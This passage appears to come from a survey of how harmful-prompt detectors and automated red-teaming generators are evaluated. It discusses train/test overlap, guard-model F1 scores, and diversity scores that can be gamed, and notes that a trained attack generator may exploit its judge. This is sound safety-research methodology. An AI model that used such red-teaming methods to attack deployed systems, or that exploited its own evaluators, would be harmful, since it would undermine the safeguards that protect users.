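A test can also be too similar to the system's training data. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, checked this for a harmful-prompt detector they had trained on WildGuardMix and tested on WildJailbreak. Because the two datasets share a source, WildChat, the researchers added a reduced test of 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared few two-word sequences with the training data and used tactics absent from it.

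| System | F1, full test | F1, reduced test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their detector | 98.4 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| A simpler classifier with the same training data | 94.2 | 90.1 | 4.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 96.9 | 94.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 1.6 |

The drops are modest, and overlap may not explain most of them. Scores also fell for ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 3, two existing guard models that, according to Mohammad and Bayazıt, had no overlap with WildGuardMix. The 412 prompts may just be harder. The detector lost only about half a point more than the two guard models did on average, a difference that could easily be chance in a test of this size.

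The reduced test did reverse one ranking, with ShieldGemma 2 slightly ahead of Llama Guard 3 on the full test and slightly behind on the reduced one. Mohammad and Bayazıt also say their detector kept a lead of about 2.5 to 3 points over guard models, but its lead over Llama Guard 3 on the reduced test was 0.9 points. Filtering for overlap seems worthwhile, but it needs a comparison system that never saw the training data, as in this case. Otherwise, if the filtered test is harder, the drop in scores will look like evidence of memorisation.

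### Diversity scores as targets

Any score can become less informative once developers try to raise it. A generator rewarded for distance between embeddings can earn the reward by changing the story around a request instead of the request itself. This risk is growing because many generators are now trained for diversity. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several methods that reward novelty or difference from past attacks.

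*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* found that each diversity score tended to be higher for datasets that researchers had selected by that score's own criterion, whether or not models trained on those datasets performed well.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* rewards a generator for producing a successful attack that matches an assigned harm category and attack style, rather than for embedding distance, which it considers a poor guide to both. Against Llama 3.1 8B, this method covered 96% of the combinations of 14 categories and 11 styles. GFlowNets, an earlier method that uses embedding distance to keep its examples varied, covered 74%.

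But the new method was trained to fill the grid, so the result is open to the same objection. The same models also judged category and style in both training and the main evaluation. To check for this, the researchers had a model they hadn't used in training relabel the styles. They then recalculated a score that adds up the harmfulness of the best attack in each cell. It fell from 102.2 to 96.2 for their method and from 80.2 to 71.7 for GFlowNets, so their method still led.

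This makes it unlikely that the advantage came from quirks in how one model labels styles. However, the judge of harmfulness and category stayed the same, so the method may still have exploited that judge. The advantage may also depend on this list of 11 styles. The researchers acknowledge that another list could change the scores and leave that question to future work.

The general remedy is to report several measures that nobody optimised. A developer who filters prompts by Self-BLEU could report the Vendi Score under an unrelated encoder and have people sort a random sample into harm categories. Even a score that nobody optimised is only moderately reliable, since no measure in EmbDivBench tracked variety, balance and disparity well on real sentences. The protection is also temporary, because developers who use a measure to choose between versions of a dataset are then optimising that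 measure too.
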